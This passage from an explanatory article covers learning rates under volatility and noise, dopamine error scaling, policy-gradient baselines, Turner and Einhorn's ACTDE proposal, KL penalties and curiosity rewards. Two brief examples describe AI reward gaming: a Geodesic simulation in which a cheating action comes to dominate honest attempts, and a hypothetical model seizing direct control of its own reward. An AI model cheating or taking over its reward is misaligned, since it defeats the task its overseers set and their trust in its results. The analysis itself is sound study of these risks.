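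In a second experiment, 18 people did a shorter version of the task in a brain scanner. When they saw an outcome, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, increased with the simulated learner's estimate of volatility. People in whom this increase was stronger also had higher average learning rates, but this correlation doesn't show that the region sets the learning rate. With fewer trials, the difference in learning rates between the phases was only a trend.

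Behrens and colleagues showed the learning rates only in a plot, but a later experiment with a similar design gives an idea of their size. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) had 75 people bet on races between two cars. In the stable task, one car won 80% of the time. In the volatile task, the better car changed every 20 races. The average learning rate was 0.16 in the stable task and 0.47 in the volatile one.

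That difference has a large effect on behaviour. Suppose someone thinks a car has an 80% chance of winning, and it loses. With a learning rate of 0.16, the estimate falls to 67% and the car is still the favourite. With a rate of 0.47, it falls to 42% and the other car becomes the favourite. However, Behrens's participants had to work out how volatile the task was, while Blain and Rutledge told theirs which task was stable and which was volatile, and expected this to widen the gap between the learning rates.

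*Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* reports an even wider gap, with average learning rates of 0.03 in a stable condition and 0.68 in a volatile one, where the best possible rate was 0.75. But in *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments*, adolescents and adults had lower learning rates in the volatile environment, although the researchers had designed it to favour higher ones. The participants adapted by making their choices more random, which also helps a forager notice when another option has improved. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* calls the experimental evidence "equivocal". People can raise their learning rates when rewards are volatile, but whether they do seems to depend on the task.

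### Telling volatility from noise

These choice tasks do not show whether people can distinguish volatility from noise. Piray and Daw point out that when an outcome can only be right or wrong, its average determines its variance, so an experimenter can't change the noise without changing the average. In Behrens's task, the variance around the current average was 0.19 in the stable phase and 0.16 in the volatile phase, so the noise hardly changed.

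A learner can estimate both volatility and noise because they have opposite effects on the correlation between successive rewards. Volatility increases the correlation because the next reward tends to resemble the latest one when the average changes. Noise reduces it, since a reward that is high because of noise is usually followed by a lower one.

A learner that underestimates noise can mistake it for volatility and learn too fast. Suppose the commuter's journeys have a volatility of 3 and a noise of 36, but she assumes the noise is only 4. The variance of the change from one journey to the next is the volatility plus twice the noise, because both journeys are noisy, so it is 3 + 72 = 75. She attributes 8 of this to noise and the other 67 to volatility. With a prior uncertainty of 1, her learning rate is 68/72 = 0.94, when it should be 0.1. A journey that takes ten minutes longer than forecast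 now adds more than nine minutes to her next forecast, even though most of the delay was chance.

Piray and Daw built a model that estimates both volatility and noise, then disabled each part in turn. Without the part that estimates noise, the model learned faster as noise increased. Without the part that estimates volatility, it learned more slowly as volatility increased. Both responses are the reverse of what they should be, because the model treated noise as volatility in the first case and volatility as noise in the second.

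The full model also helps reconcile the two attention theories from the previous section. Geoffrey Hall and John Pearce trained rats to expect a moderate shock after a tone, then made the shock stronger. Rats that had a few surprising trials without a shock before the change learned about the stronger shock faster. This fits the Pearce–Hall theory that surprise speeds up later learning. But when a light has predicted food only half the time, animals take longer to stop responding once the food stops, which fits Mackintosh's theory that animals learn more slowly about unreliable cues. The model treats a sudden run of surprises after a stable period as volatility, and surprises spread evenly through training as noise. A model that estimates only volatility wrongly predicts that the animals with unreliable food will learn faster.

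Experiments on rats with damage to the amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, also support the theory. A change in how often a light and a tone led to food made healthy rats learn faster afterwards, but it made rats with amygdala damage learn more slowly. A general loss of the ability to adjust learning rates would have removed the effect, not reversed it. Piray and Daw reproduced the reversal by disabling the model's estimate of volatility. Because they fitted these experiments after the fact, the match shows that the theory can explain the results, but not that it predicted them.

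They also propose that anxious people underestimate noise and so treat chance setbacks as signs that the world has changed. If so, anxious people should have higher learning rates, especially when the average reward is stable. A study of 122 people found that the more anxious participants were more likely to switch options after a loss. An earlier, smaller study by Michael Browning and colleagues found no significant overall effect of anxiety on learning rates.

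Recent experiments have varied noise and volatility separately. In *Trait anxiety selectively amplifies reward learning under uncertainty*, people with high anxiety learned faster from rewards when volatility was slow and noise was medium or high. Piray and Daw's explanation predicts a clear difference under these conditions. But the researchers had preregistered a different prediction, that anxiety would mainly raise learning from punishment, so the reward result needs replication. In *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning*, 32 volunteers completed four blocks of 60 choices, one for each combination of high or low volatility and noise. Their learning rates did not change in simple proportion to prediction errors.

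People without an anxiety disorder may also give noise too much weight. In *Signed and unsigned reward prediction errors dynamically enhance learning and memory*, people repeatedly predicted how much a category of pictures was worth. The researchers calculated the learning rate by dividing each change in a prediction by the error before it. Larger errors led to higher learning rates, even in an experiment where the average value of each category never changed. Early errors in that experiment were informative because people were still learning the averages, but a model in which surprise raised the learning rate fitted better even when the rate could also decline with practice.

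### Dividing the error by the noise

A brain could respond to noisy rewards by lowering its learning rate or by shrinking the prediction error before using it. Researchers can't tell which from behaviour alone, because both can change the estimate by the same amount. If the error is 20 and the standard deviation of the rewards is 10, dividing the error by 10 and applying a learning rate of 0.5 changes the estimate by 1. Leaving the error at 20 and applying a rate of 0.05 also changes it by 1. Recordings of the error signal can help show whether the brain shrinks the error.

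Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz made such recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys in 2005. Möller, Manohar and Bogacz (2022) explain in *Uncertainty–guided learning with scaled prediction errors in the basal ganglia* that each of the experiment's three pictures signalled a 50% chance of a different amount of juice.

| Juice, if it came | Average expected | Prediction error when it came | Standard deviation | Error divided by standard deviation |
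| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 ml | 0.025 ml | 0.025 ml | 0.025 ml | 1 |
| 0.15 ml | 0.075 ml | 0.075 ml | 0.075 ml | 1 |
| 0.5 ml | 0.25 ml | 0.25 ml | 0.25 ml | 1 |

The errors differ by a factor of ten, but the neurons' responses did not grow with the amount of juice. We would expect this if the neurons signal the error divided by the standard deviation. They could instead be dividing by the range, the gap between the largest and smallest possible reward, because in this experiment the range is always twice the standard deviation.

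Möller and colleagues describe a later experiment by Rothenhoefer and colleagues that distinguished between these possibilities. It used two sets of rewards with the same range but different standard deviations. For rewards that differed from the average by the same amount, the neurons responded more strongly in the set with the smaller standard deviation. Dividing by the range would have produced equal responses.

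In *Scaling prediction errors to reward variability benefits error-driven learning in humans*, Diederen and Schultz (2015) looked for a similar adjustment in people's predictions. Thirty-one volunteers predicted numbers of points before each was drawn from one of six distributions, with averages of 35 or 65 and standard deviations of 5, 10 or 15. A bar on the screen showed whether the variability was small, medium or large, so the volunteers did not have to infer it from the outcomes.

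Participants' learning rates started lower when the standard deviation was larger. In most people they also fell with practice, as a Kalman filter's learning rate does when the average is stable. A model that scaled the prediction errors fitted significantly better than simpler models for 16 of the 31 people. The group result depended partly on how the researchers counted parameters. A stricter comparison initially favoured the model without scaling, but it favoured the scaling model once the researchers removed three parameters for people's starting guesses about variability.

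People who moderately scaled their errors predicted the averages more accurately, and their accuracy varied less between the distributions. Too much scaling made predictions worse. Dividing an error of 15 by a standard deviation of 15 gives 1, so even a learning rate of 1 would move the prediction by only one point. People did not scale their errors in the practice sessions, which suggests that they first had to learn what the bars meant.

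### A model that learns the mean and the standard deviation

Möller and colleagues propose a simple way for a brain to learn the standard deviation as well as the average:

scaled error = (reward − estimated mean) / estimated standard deviation

change in mean = first rate × scaled error

change in standard deviation = second rate × (scaled error² − 1)

If the estimated standard deviation is correct, the squared scaled error averages 1 and the last line averages zero. If rewards vary more than the learner expects, the estimate rises.

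Suppose the estimated mean is 50, the estimated standard deviation is 10, and a reward of 70 arrives. The error is 20, which becomes 2 when divided by the standard deviation. With the learning rates that Möller and colleagues used in their simulations, 1 for the mean and 0.01 for the standard deviation, the mean rises to 52 and the standard deviation to 10.03. This corrects a tenth of the error, but if the standard deviation had been 5, the update would have corrected a fifth. GRPO, the method for training language models from the first section, also divides by a standard deviation, but calculates it from the current group of answers instead of learning it over time.

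In simulations with noisy rewards and a slowly changing average, this model predicted about as well as the best fixed-rate learner at each level of noise, and nearly as well as a Kalman filter that knew the true variances. It did worse when noise was low compared with volatility, because it corrected too much of each error. When the first rate is matched to the volatility, the model corrects a fraction of each error equal to the square root of the ratio of volatility to noise. In the commuter example, with a volatility of 3 and a noise of 36, that fraction is 0.29, close to the Kalman filter's steady rate of 0.25. With a noise of 4, the fraction is 0.87, far above the correct 0.57.

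The model also doesn't distinguish volatility from noise. If the average starts changing faster, the errors grow, the estimated standard deviation rises, and the model corrects a smaller share of each error when it should correct more. *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* (Piray and Daw, 2020) had earlier presented a Kalman filter that learns volatility instead, using a second error-correcting rule.

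### Dopamine and the learning rate

If dopamine errors shrink when rewards are noisy, they might also grow when rewards are volatile. The dopamine signal would then already be the error multiplied by the learning rate. Mah, Golden and Constantinople (2024) tested this in rats in *Dopamine transients encode reward prediction errors independent of learning rates*.

A tone told each rat how much water a trial offered, from 5 to 80 microlitres. The task switched without any signal between blocks that offered only the three smallest amounts, only the three largest, or all five. The rats started trials faster when recent offers had been larger, so the researchers used this speed to measure how much reward the rats expected. Across 347 rats, learning rates were higher in the first ten trials of a block with all five amounts than in the last ten. For prediction errors of the same size, the rats changed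 their speed more when the offer was stronger evidence that the block had changed.

The researchers measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of 14 rats. It behaved like a prediction error, since an offer of 20 microlitres increased dopamine in the poor blocks and reduced it in the rich ones. But an error of a given size caused about the same dopamine response early and late in the block, although the rats learned more from it early on. The effect of past rewards on the dopamine signal did not change either. Something other than the size of this signal must have made the rats learn faster early on.

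This result is compatible with the evidence for scaling, because the first and last ten trials offered the same five amounts, so the noise was the same and only the rats' beliefs about the block differed. Dopamine neurons could adjust their errors for noise while another system adjusts the learning rate for volatility. Mah and colleagues suggest that this other system involves serotonin, because in other experiments serotonin neurons responded to this kind of uncertainty, and stimulating them could change learning rates in mice.

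The finding is limited to one brain region and to rats that already knew the task well. In 2023, Luke Coddington and colleagues reported that dopamine in the same region does set the learning rate in animals new to a task. Mah and colleagues think this difference in experience could explain the disagreement, because a novice must learn how to behave, while an expert only has to work out which block it is in.

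## A simple choice task that pays the same for every action

In a computer program, we can calculate exactly what a constant reward does because we know the learning rule. With animals and people, researchers have to infer the rule from behaviour or brain recordings. The simplest setting is a two-armed bandit, named after the slot machines called one-armed bandits. The learner chooses action A or action B, gets a reward, and then faces the same choice again. Its choices don't affect later rewards.

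The learner here is the policy-gradient kind from the first section.

### The softmax policy

The policy holds one number for each action, called a logit. A higher logit makes the action more likely, but it isn't a forecast of reward. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of A = e^(logit of A) / (e^(logit of A) + e^(logit of B))

Here e is about 2.718. Only the gap between the logits matters, so adding 1,000 to both changes nothing.

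| Logit of A minus logit of B | Probability of A | Probability of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

However large the gap becomes, neither probability reaches 0 or 1, so training can always widen it further.

### Deriving the policy gradient

Training aims to raise the average reward, which is the probability of A times its reward plus the probability of B times its reward. The policy gradient is the set of slopes that give the change in this average as each logit rises. The rewards themselves are fixed, so only the probabilities change:

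slope of average reward = sum over actions of (reward × slope of probability)

The learner can't calculate this sum directly, because it sees a reward only for the action it takes. But the slope of a logarithm is the slope of the original quantity divided by that quantity, so the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm:

slope of average reward = sum over actions of (probability × reward × slope of log-probability)

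A sum weighted by probabilities is an average, so the policy gradient is the average of reward × slope of log-probability over the actions the policy takes. The learner can try one action, multiply its reward by the slope of its log-probability, and get an estimate of the gradient that is correct on average.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named the slope of the log-probability the "characteristic eligibility". If p is the probability of A, the eligibility for A's logit is 1 − p when the learner chooses A and −p when it chooses B. Its average under the policy is:

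p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × (−p) = 0

The same is true of any policy. Probabilities always add up to 1, so whatever one action gains, the others must lose.

### Why a constant reward has no gradient

The covariance of two quantities measures how far they rise and fall together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Because the eligibility averages zero, the second part disappears, which leaves:

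policy gradient = covariance of reward and eligibility

A constant has no covariance with anything. If both actions pay 1, or both pay 1,000, the gradient is zero for every possible policy.

When each action has its own fixed reward, the slope for A's logit is p × (1 − p) × (reward for A − reward for B). With p at 0.7 and rewards of 1 and 0, the slope is 0.21. With rewards of 101 and 100, the two parts of the average are 0.7 × 0.3 × 101 = 21.21 and 0.3 × (−0.7) × 100 = −21, which also add up to 0.21.

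A covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so there is also a limit on the gradient when rewards vary only a little:

size of the slope ≤ standard deviation of reward × standard deviation of eligibility

The second term depends only on the policy. For a softmax it is the square root of p × (1 − p), which is at most 0.5. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.01, the slope can't exceed 0.005, so a reward with little spread can make training slow even if it ranks the actions correctly.

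A wide spread of rewards can still produce no gradient. Suppose each action gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability. The standard deviation of the reward is 1, but the gradient is still zero because the reward doesn't depend on the action chosen.

### One step with and without a baseline

These results describe the average update. A real learner moves after every try, or after a small batch of tries. The update after one try, as *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) sets it out, is:

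change in the chosen action's logit = step size × (reward − baseline) × (1 − that action's probability)

change in any other action's logit = −step size × (reward − baseline) × that action's probability

A policy chooses each of two actions with probability 0.5, receives a reward of 1 for either, and learns with a step size of 0.1. Without a baseline, the logit of the chosen action rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and the other logit falls by 0.05. This raises the probability of the chosen action from 0.5 to 0.525, even though both actions give the same reward. With a baseline of 1, the reward minus the baseline is zero, so neither logit changes.

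The average update without a baseline is also zero, because the learner is equally likely to push the policy in either direction. The average stays zero at other action probabilities, though the steps in the two directions then differ in size.

| Probability of A | Change in A's logit after choosing A | Change in A's logit after choosing B | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
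| 0.9 | +0.01 | −0.09 | 0 |
| 0.99 | +0.001 | −0.099 | 0 |

Steps that average zero form a random walk, which can end up far from where it started. At these settings, the policy takes roughly 600 tries on average to give one of the actions a probability of 0.9, and which action it favors is random. It can then stay there for a long time, because most of its steps are tiny and the large steps back are rare. Doubling the constant reward to 2 doubles every step and cuts the expected time to about 150 tries. Without a baseline, a larger constant reward therefore makes the learner less stable, even though the reward carries no information.

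With this rule the policy eventually drifts back. Under an older rule that Williams discusses, called linear reward-inaction, the policy always ends up choosing a single action for good. The rule adjusts the probabilities directly, moving the chosen action's probability a fraction of the remaining distance to 1. At the same settings, choosing A twice in a row would raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.55 and then to 0.595. If every action gives the same reward, the chance that the policy settles on A equals A's starting probability.

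A correct baseline stops the wandering only if every reward is identical. With the random rewards of 0 or 2, each try still moves the chosen action's logit up or down by 0.05, even with the best baseline.

### Baselines from REINFORCE to shifted rewards

Williams gave the name REINFORCE to the family of rules that multiply a step size, a reward minus a baseline, and an eligibility. He proved that if the step size is the same throughout, their average update follows the gradient of the average reward for any baseline that doesn't depend on the action the learner has just chosen. This is because the eligibility averages to zero, as shown above, and still does when multiplied by a baseline that is the same for every action.

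Williams acknowledged that the proof therefore gives no guidance on which baseline to use. Based on simulations, he thought the choice could greatly affect the speed of learning and sometimes the outcome. His simplest example has two actions with different positive rewards, such as 2 for A and 1 for B. Without a baseline, choosing B makes B more likely, so the learner takes a biased random walk and may settle on the worse action. With a baseline of 1.5, choosing either action makes A more likely.

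He found a similar problem in a learner that picks a number from a bell curve and adjusts the curve's centre and width. If the rewards were never negative and there was no baseline, the width could shrink to zero, so that the learner stopped exploring before the centre had reached the best value.

Williams recommended a baseline from Richard Sutton's 1984 doctoral thesis, where Sutton called the method reinforcement comparison. The baseline is a running average of past rewards, updated by the same rule as the lever-presser's estimate in the first section. Reward minus baseline is a reward prediction error, with one forecast shared by all the actions. On a bandit that always gives a reward of 1, the error halves after each try if we use the lever-presser's starting forecast and learning rate. The first few choices still shift the policy in a random direction, but with a step size of 0.1, all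 the shifts together can't raise either action's probability above about 0.55.

Sutton and Andrew Barto later tested this kind of baseline on 2,000 randomly generated bandits with ten actions each. They drew each action's average reward from a bell curve centred on 4 instead of 0, and added noise to every reward. The higher rewards didn't affect the learner that subtracted its average reward. Without the baseline, the learner was significantly worse at finding the best action over 1,000 tries.

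If ten actions are equally likely and the step size is 0.1, a single update without a baseline raises the chosen action's logit by 0.36 after a typical reward of 4 and by 0.45 after a good reward of 5. With a baseline of 4, those increases become 0 and 0.09. The useful difference is 0.09 in both cases, but without the baseline the learner also adds 0.36 to the logit of whichever action it tries.

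### When the baseline decides which action wins

Researchers usually say that baselines help by reducing the variance of the updates. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) argue that this explanation misses something important. They mostly studied the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the chosen action, so rare actions get large updates.

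The simplest bandit has a good arm that pays 1 and a bad arm that pays 0. Subtracting a baseline of −1 gives advantages of 2 and 1. Both are positive, so whichever arm the learner tries becomes more likely. At each of three step sizes, the learner did 100 runs of 200 steps. It ended on the bad arm in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

The trap is permanent in some runs. Suppose the arms start out equally likely, the step size is 0.1, and the learner picks the bad arm. The gap between the logits moves by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the good arm's probability falls to 0.45. A second bad pick lowers it to 0.41. Each bad pick moves the gap by at least 0.1, so the good arm's probability shrinks fast enough that the learner has a real chance of never choosing it again. By the same reasoning, without a baseline this learner could lock permanently onto either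 arm of a bandit that gives a reward of 1 for both.

Under the ordinary policy gradient, the steps towards the bad arm get smaller as the policy chooses the good arm less often. Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary version eventually reaches the good arm in this bandit, but in their simulations it could stay near the bad arm for a long time when the baseline was negative.

To separate the effect of the baseline from that of variance, they calculated the baseline that minimizes the variance of the updates, then shifted it up or down by 0.5. The two shifted baselines give updates with the same variance. They tried both on a bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that chose these arms about 0.6%, 12% and 88% of the time. With the lower baseline, some of the 15 runs ended on the arm with reward 0.7. With the higher baseline, all 15 ended on the best arm, although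 progress could be slower. Even the minimum-variance baseline sometimes led to the wrong arm.

A low baseline makes most rewards look good, so the learner repeats what it has already done, which Chung and colleagues call "committal" behaviour. A high baseline makes most rewards look disappointing, so the learner moves away from its recent choices. In this bandit, any baseline between 0.7 and 1 would make the best arm more likely on every step, but setting one requires knowing the two highest rewards in advance.

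The policy's own average reward is a more practical baseline, and it also led to the best arm in their runs. It helps because it rises as the policy improves. At the start the average is only about 0.09, so the second-best arm has a large positive advantage. If the policy starts choosing that arm nearly all the time, the average approaches 0.7 and the arm's advantage disappears, while the best arm keeps an advantage of almost 0.3. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that such a baseline can ensure that the natural policy gradient finds the best policy. It also suggests that the less aggressive updates may matter more than the lower variance.

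The proofs cover bandits, but Chung and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated maze of four rooms. The nearer rooms held rewards of 0.3 and 0.6, and the furthest held a reward of 1. When they lowered the baseline by 1, the learner got stuck on a policy that never reached a reward. Learners with higher baselines received more reward, but they kept behaving somewhat randomly and did not quite settle on the best route.

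Another solution is to make the learner keep trying every action. Chung and colleagues prove that the natural policy gradient finds the best action with any bounded baseline if the learner samples each action often enough and corrects its updates for the altered sampling. The baseline then matters less, but the learner has to keep trying some actions that look bad.

### Two equal rewards and one worse one

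The probabilities of two actions with the same reward can still drift apart when a third action has a lower reward. Researchers at Geodesic, a group that studies how training shapes the behaviour of AI models, simulated this case in 2026. They used a softmax policy and RLOO, the method from the first section that compares each sampled answer with the others in its group.

For a softmax policy, the slope of the expected reward with respect to an action's logit is the action's probability times its advantage. Suppose three actions give rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the policy chooses them with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The average reward is 0.5, so both good actions have an advantage of +0.5. Their slopes are 0.15 and 0.10 because the policy chooses the first more often, so the gap between them widens even though their rewards are equal. Geodesic proved that under the smooth, averaged version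 of the update, whichever good action starts out more likely keeps extending its lead as long as the third action has any probability. When the two good actions started equally likely, random sampling determined which one got ahead, and the final policies varied more between runs when batches were small and steps were large.

The same effect can temporarily favour a lower reward. In another of their examples, an honest attempt at a task works 80% of the time, while a cheat always works. Suppose the policy makes honest attempts 30% of the time, cheats 2% of the time and otherwise fails. The average reward is 0.26, and the slopes are 0.3 × 0.54 = 0.162 for honesty and 0.02 × 0.74 = 0.015 for cheating, so the probability of an honest attempt grows much faster at first. Once the policy is honest 95% of the time, cheats 4% and fails 1%, the average reward is 0.8. Honest attempts then have zero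 advantage and only cheating has a positive one, so cheating comes to dominate with enough training.

Geodesic's researchers stress that the simulation does not show that large language models behave this way. A language model uses the same network for all its answers, so changing the probability of one also changes the probabilities of others. The simulation can't reproduce this effect because it gives each action a separate logit.

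### Turner and Einhorn's argument about repeated rewards

In the examples so far, a policy-gradient learner keeps moving towards the best action for as long as another action has some probability. Turner and Einhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, argue that this is a flaw. They were concerned about mode collapse, where a model that could produce many outputs concentrates on one or a few. They wanted each kind of rewarded event to change the policy by a limited amount in total, however often it happened.

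In this example, a model completes the phrase "We had a" with either "wedding", which earns a reward of 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. As in PPO, the baseline is a forecast of the reward in that situation and doesn't depend on which word the model chooses. The forecast starts at 0 and has a learning rate of 1, so after each choice it equals the reward just received. The update adds the whole prediction error to the chosen word's logit to keep the arithmetic simple.

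Turner and Einhorn propose replacing the shared forecast with a separate one for each word, which they call the action-conditioned temporal-difference error (ACTDE). The table shows the same four choices under both rules.

| Word chosen | Reward | Error from shared forecast | Probability of "wedding" | Error from the word's own forecast | Probability of "wedding" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
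| wedding | 1 | +1 | 0.73 | +1 | 0.73 |
| party | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.82 | +0.5 | 0.62 |
| party | 0.5 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.62 |
| wedding | 1 | +0.5 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.62 |

With the shared forecast, each "party" that follows a "wedding" earns less than predicted, and the next "wedding" earns more. Both errors make "wedding" more likely, so its probability approaches 1. With a separate forecast for each word, both errors reach zero after the model has tried each word once, and the policy stops changing.

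ACTDE is closer to the lever-presser from the first section than to an ordinary policy gradient, because it compares each reward with the forecast for that action. In a small table of actions, each action's logit ends up at its starting value plus the action's reward. If "pizza" has a reward of 10, "cookies" has a reward of 11 and the two start out equally likely, the final probabilities are 27% and 73%, whereas PPO would keep moving towards always choosing cookies.

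Under this rule, a constant reward eventually leaves the policy where it began, since adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. But this happens only after the learner has tried every action. If both actions give a reward of 1, the probability of the first one chosen rises from 0.5 to 0.73 and returns to 0.5 only when the learner tries the other. If both give 10, the first choice raises that action's logit by 10, and the learner would then need about 22,000 tries on average to pick the other. Better initial forecasts would avoid this delay. Turner and Einhorn speculate that higher rewards everywhere might cause temporary mode collapse.

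A limited push can also be very large. They consider a choice between an action with a reward of 100, in which the model takes direct control of its own reward, and an alternative with a reward of 10. They report that ACTDE would end up choosing the first action about 99.98% of the time. Their own formula gives far more extreme odds of over 10^39 to one, because the logit gap is 90. How much protection the method provides therefore depends on the scale of the rewards.

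### Objections to the proposal

One commenter on the post blamed the learning rate of 1 for making the example's forecast jump between 0.5 and 1, when it should stay near the average reward. The commenter added that these jumps do not cause mode collapse. Turner replied that they did in his example, and that ACTDE converges even with a constant learning rate.

The commenter seems to be right about the cause. Suppose the policy chooses "wedding" 88% of the time and the baseline equals the average reward, 0.94. "Wedding" still has an advantage of +0.06 and "party" has −0.44, so training continues to favour "wedding". An accurate baseline slows the shift towards "wedding" but doesn't end it, because the rule maximises the average reward and "wedding" earns a higher reward.

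ACTDE stops learning because it no longer maximises the average reward. Its baseline depends on the chosen action, which violates the condition in Williams's proof. Once every forecast is correct, all the errors are zero, even if the policy mostly chooses a poor action. Another commenter pointed out that an earlier method, Q-Prop, also used action-dependent baselines but added a correction term to preserve the original objective. Later work found that those baselines barely reduced variance and that Q-Prop's advantage had come from a bug. Turner and Einhorn deliberately omit the correction, so this history doesn't count against their aim, but it does show that their objective is different.

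Whether the new objective is better depends on the task. Variety is useful when a model completes a sentence about a celebration, but a commenter gave the example of a robot that earns 0.1 for shelving a box correctly and −10 for potentially injuring a colleague. If the two actions start out equally likely, ACTDE ends with a logit gap of 10.1, and the robot still chooses the dangerous action about once in 24,000 choices. The ordinary policy gradient would keep reducing that probability. In reply to a similar objection, Turner wrote that he sees reward as a tool for shaping how a model makes decisions, and that training it to reason correctly shouldn't require unlimited reinforcement. That may be true of a model that generalises well, but the small tabular policies for which we can calculate ACTDE's results don't reason.

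Other comments attributed the problem to a lack of exploration. A model that has learned to output "wedding" may never learn that a longer phrase beginning with "party" earns a reward of 2. Turner and Einhorn had already made this point, and said the shared baseline discouraged "party". One commenter replied that any method that learns greedily from what it has seen can miss better options, and that researchers already have many techniques to make learners explore.

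### Tests outside small tables

Einhorn tested ACTDE on a small neural network that played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. In this game, each player cooperates or defects, and defecting against a cooperator gives the highest reward. With the rewards he used, the best strategy was to alternate between the two moves, and PPO learned to do this almost immediately.

In ten trials with ACTDE, the network at first alternated with high probability, then slowly became more random over 10,000 rounds of training, without settling on one strategy. The theory for small tables predicts a mixture that favours the strategies with higher rewards. Turner and Einhorn thought it more likely that the policy was drifting towards choosing all strategies equally, which would mean it was losing what it had learned from the rewards. The results also varied between trials and with implementation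 details.

This is weak support for ACTDE, because PPO's "collapse" was the correct solution to this game and ACTDE avoided it by playing worse. Einhorn also tried to compare the two methods on language models playing a text adventure, but could not because the models failed to learn the game. Turner later added that he had come to think training from human feedback was less responsible for mode collapse than he had believed when he wrote the argument.

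A more common way to keep a policy from changing too much is to penalise it for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *Why does Reverse KL encourage mode collapse in RL?* (2026) gives the policy that is best under this penalty:

final probability is proportional to reference probability × e^(reward / penalty strength)

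With a penalty strength of 1, this is the same end point that ACTDE reaches in a small table, and the pizza and cookies example again ends at 27% and 73%. The penalty's strength can also be adjusted, while ACTDE as proposed has no such setting. At a strength of 0.1, the one-point difference in reward becomes a logit gap of 10, and the model chooses cookies more than 99.99% of the time. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that the penalty can itself lead to a lack of variety in common settings, including when it is weak.

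When two actions earn the same reward, their rewards cancel in the formula, so if the reference policy chose one three times as often as the other, the final policy should as well. In Geodesic's simulation, which had no such penalty, the probabilities of these two actions would have moved further apart.

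## Curious agents and the noisy television

If a bandit gives the same reward for every action, a learner has no reason to prefer one. A task that almost never gives a reward has much the same effect. For example, an agent (a program that acts in some environment) searching for the exit of a maze gets a reward of 0 at every step until it happens to reach the exit. One solution is to add a second reward, which the agent generates itself whenever it sees something it failed to predict. Researchers call this a curiosity reward, or intrinsic reward, and call the task's own reward extrinsic.

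A curiosity reward uses prediction error as a proxy for discovering new places, because errors are usually larger in places the agent has rarely visited. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. One version of their agent scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games, although it was never rewarded for points. In Breakout, for example, hitting bricks creates new patterns that are hard to predict, while losing returns the agent to a familiar starting screen. In a few games the curious agent did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that the proxy often works because game designers tend to put points where players will find something new.

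### Two prediction errors

A curious agent makes two kinds of prediction. A model predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action, and its squared error becomes the reward:

curiosity reward = (next observation − predicted observation)²

For an image, the program combines the errors across all the pixels, or across a smaller set of features. The agent also forecasts the curiosity reward itself, and the error in that forecast is the reward prediction error from the first section:

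reward prediction error = curiosity reward − expected curiosity reward

The first error is what the agent earns, and the second is what changes its estimates.

In a small example, an agent can look at a white wall, which always gives an observation of 1. The model initially predicts 0, the agent initially expects no reward, and both have a learning rate of 0.5.

| Look at the wall | Predicted observation | Curiosity reward | Expected reward | Reward prediction error |
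| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.38 | −0.31 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| After many looks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent gets a large reward the first time it looks at the wall. After that, the reward shrinks faster than the agent's forecast of it, so looking at the wall brings less reward than the agent predicted. Eventually the agent has no reason to look at the wall.

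The agent can also look at a screen that shows a fair coin toss, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. If the model predicts q, its average squared error is 0.25 + (q − 0.5)², so the best prediction is 0.5. Heads then gives an error of +0.5 and tails gives −0.5, so the squared error is always 0.25, and more training can't reduce it.

Once the model consistently predicts 0.5, the screen gives a reward of exactly 0.25 every time, and the agent soon learns to expect this. Although the screen is the noisiest thing in the room, its reward is constant, so the agent no longer learns anything from it.

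The agent keeps watching because the alternatives give less reward, which is also why the lever-presser kept pressing. A policy-gradient agent would also keep shifting towards the screen, as it did towards the lever that gave 1 rather than the one that gave 0. The watching agent might not leave for a new room either. If the room is ten steps away through familiar corridors, walking there means missing 2.5 in screen rewards, and seeing the room for the first time gives only 1.

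Better training would not fix this. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) analysed a machine with an alarm that rings once or never and a display of random digits and colours whose probabilities the agent already knows. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between keeping the display on and learning whether the alarm will ever ring, after which the display goes dark. They proved that an agent that maximises surprise always keeps the display on, at every discount factor below 1. The proof concerns optimal policies, so it doesn't establish how often trained agents make the same choice.

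### The 2018 television experiment

Burda and colleagues did not see this problem in their games, so they built an environment to produce it, a simulated 3D maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Agents with only the goal reward never reached the goal. Agents with an added curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

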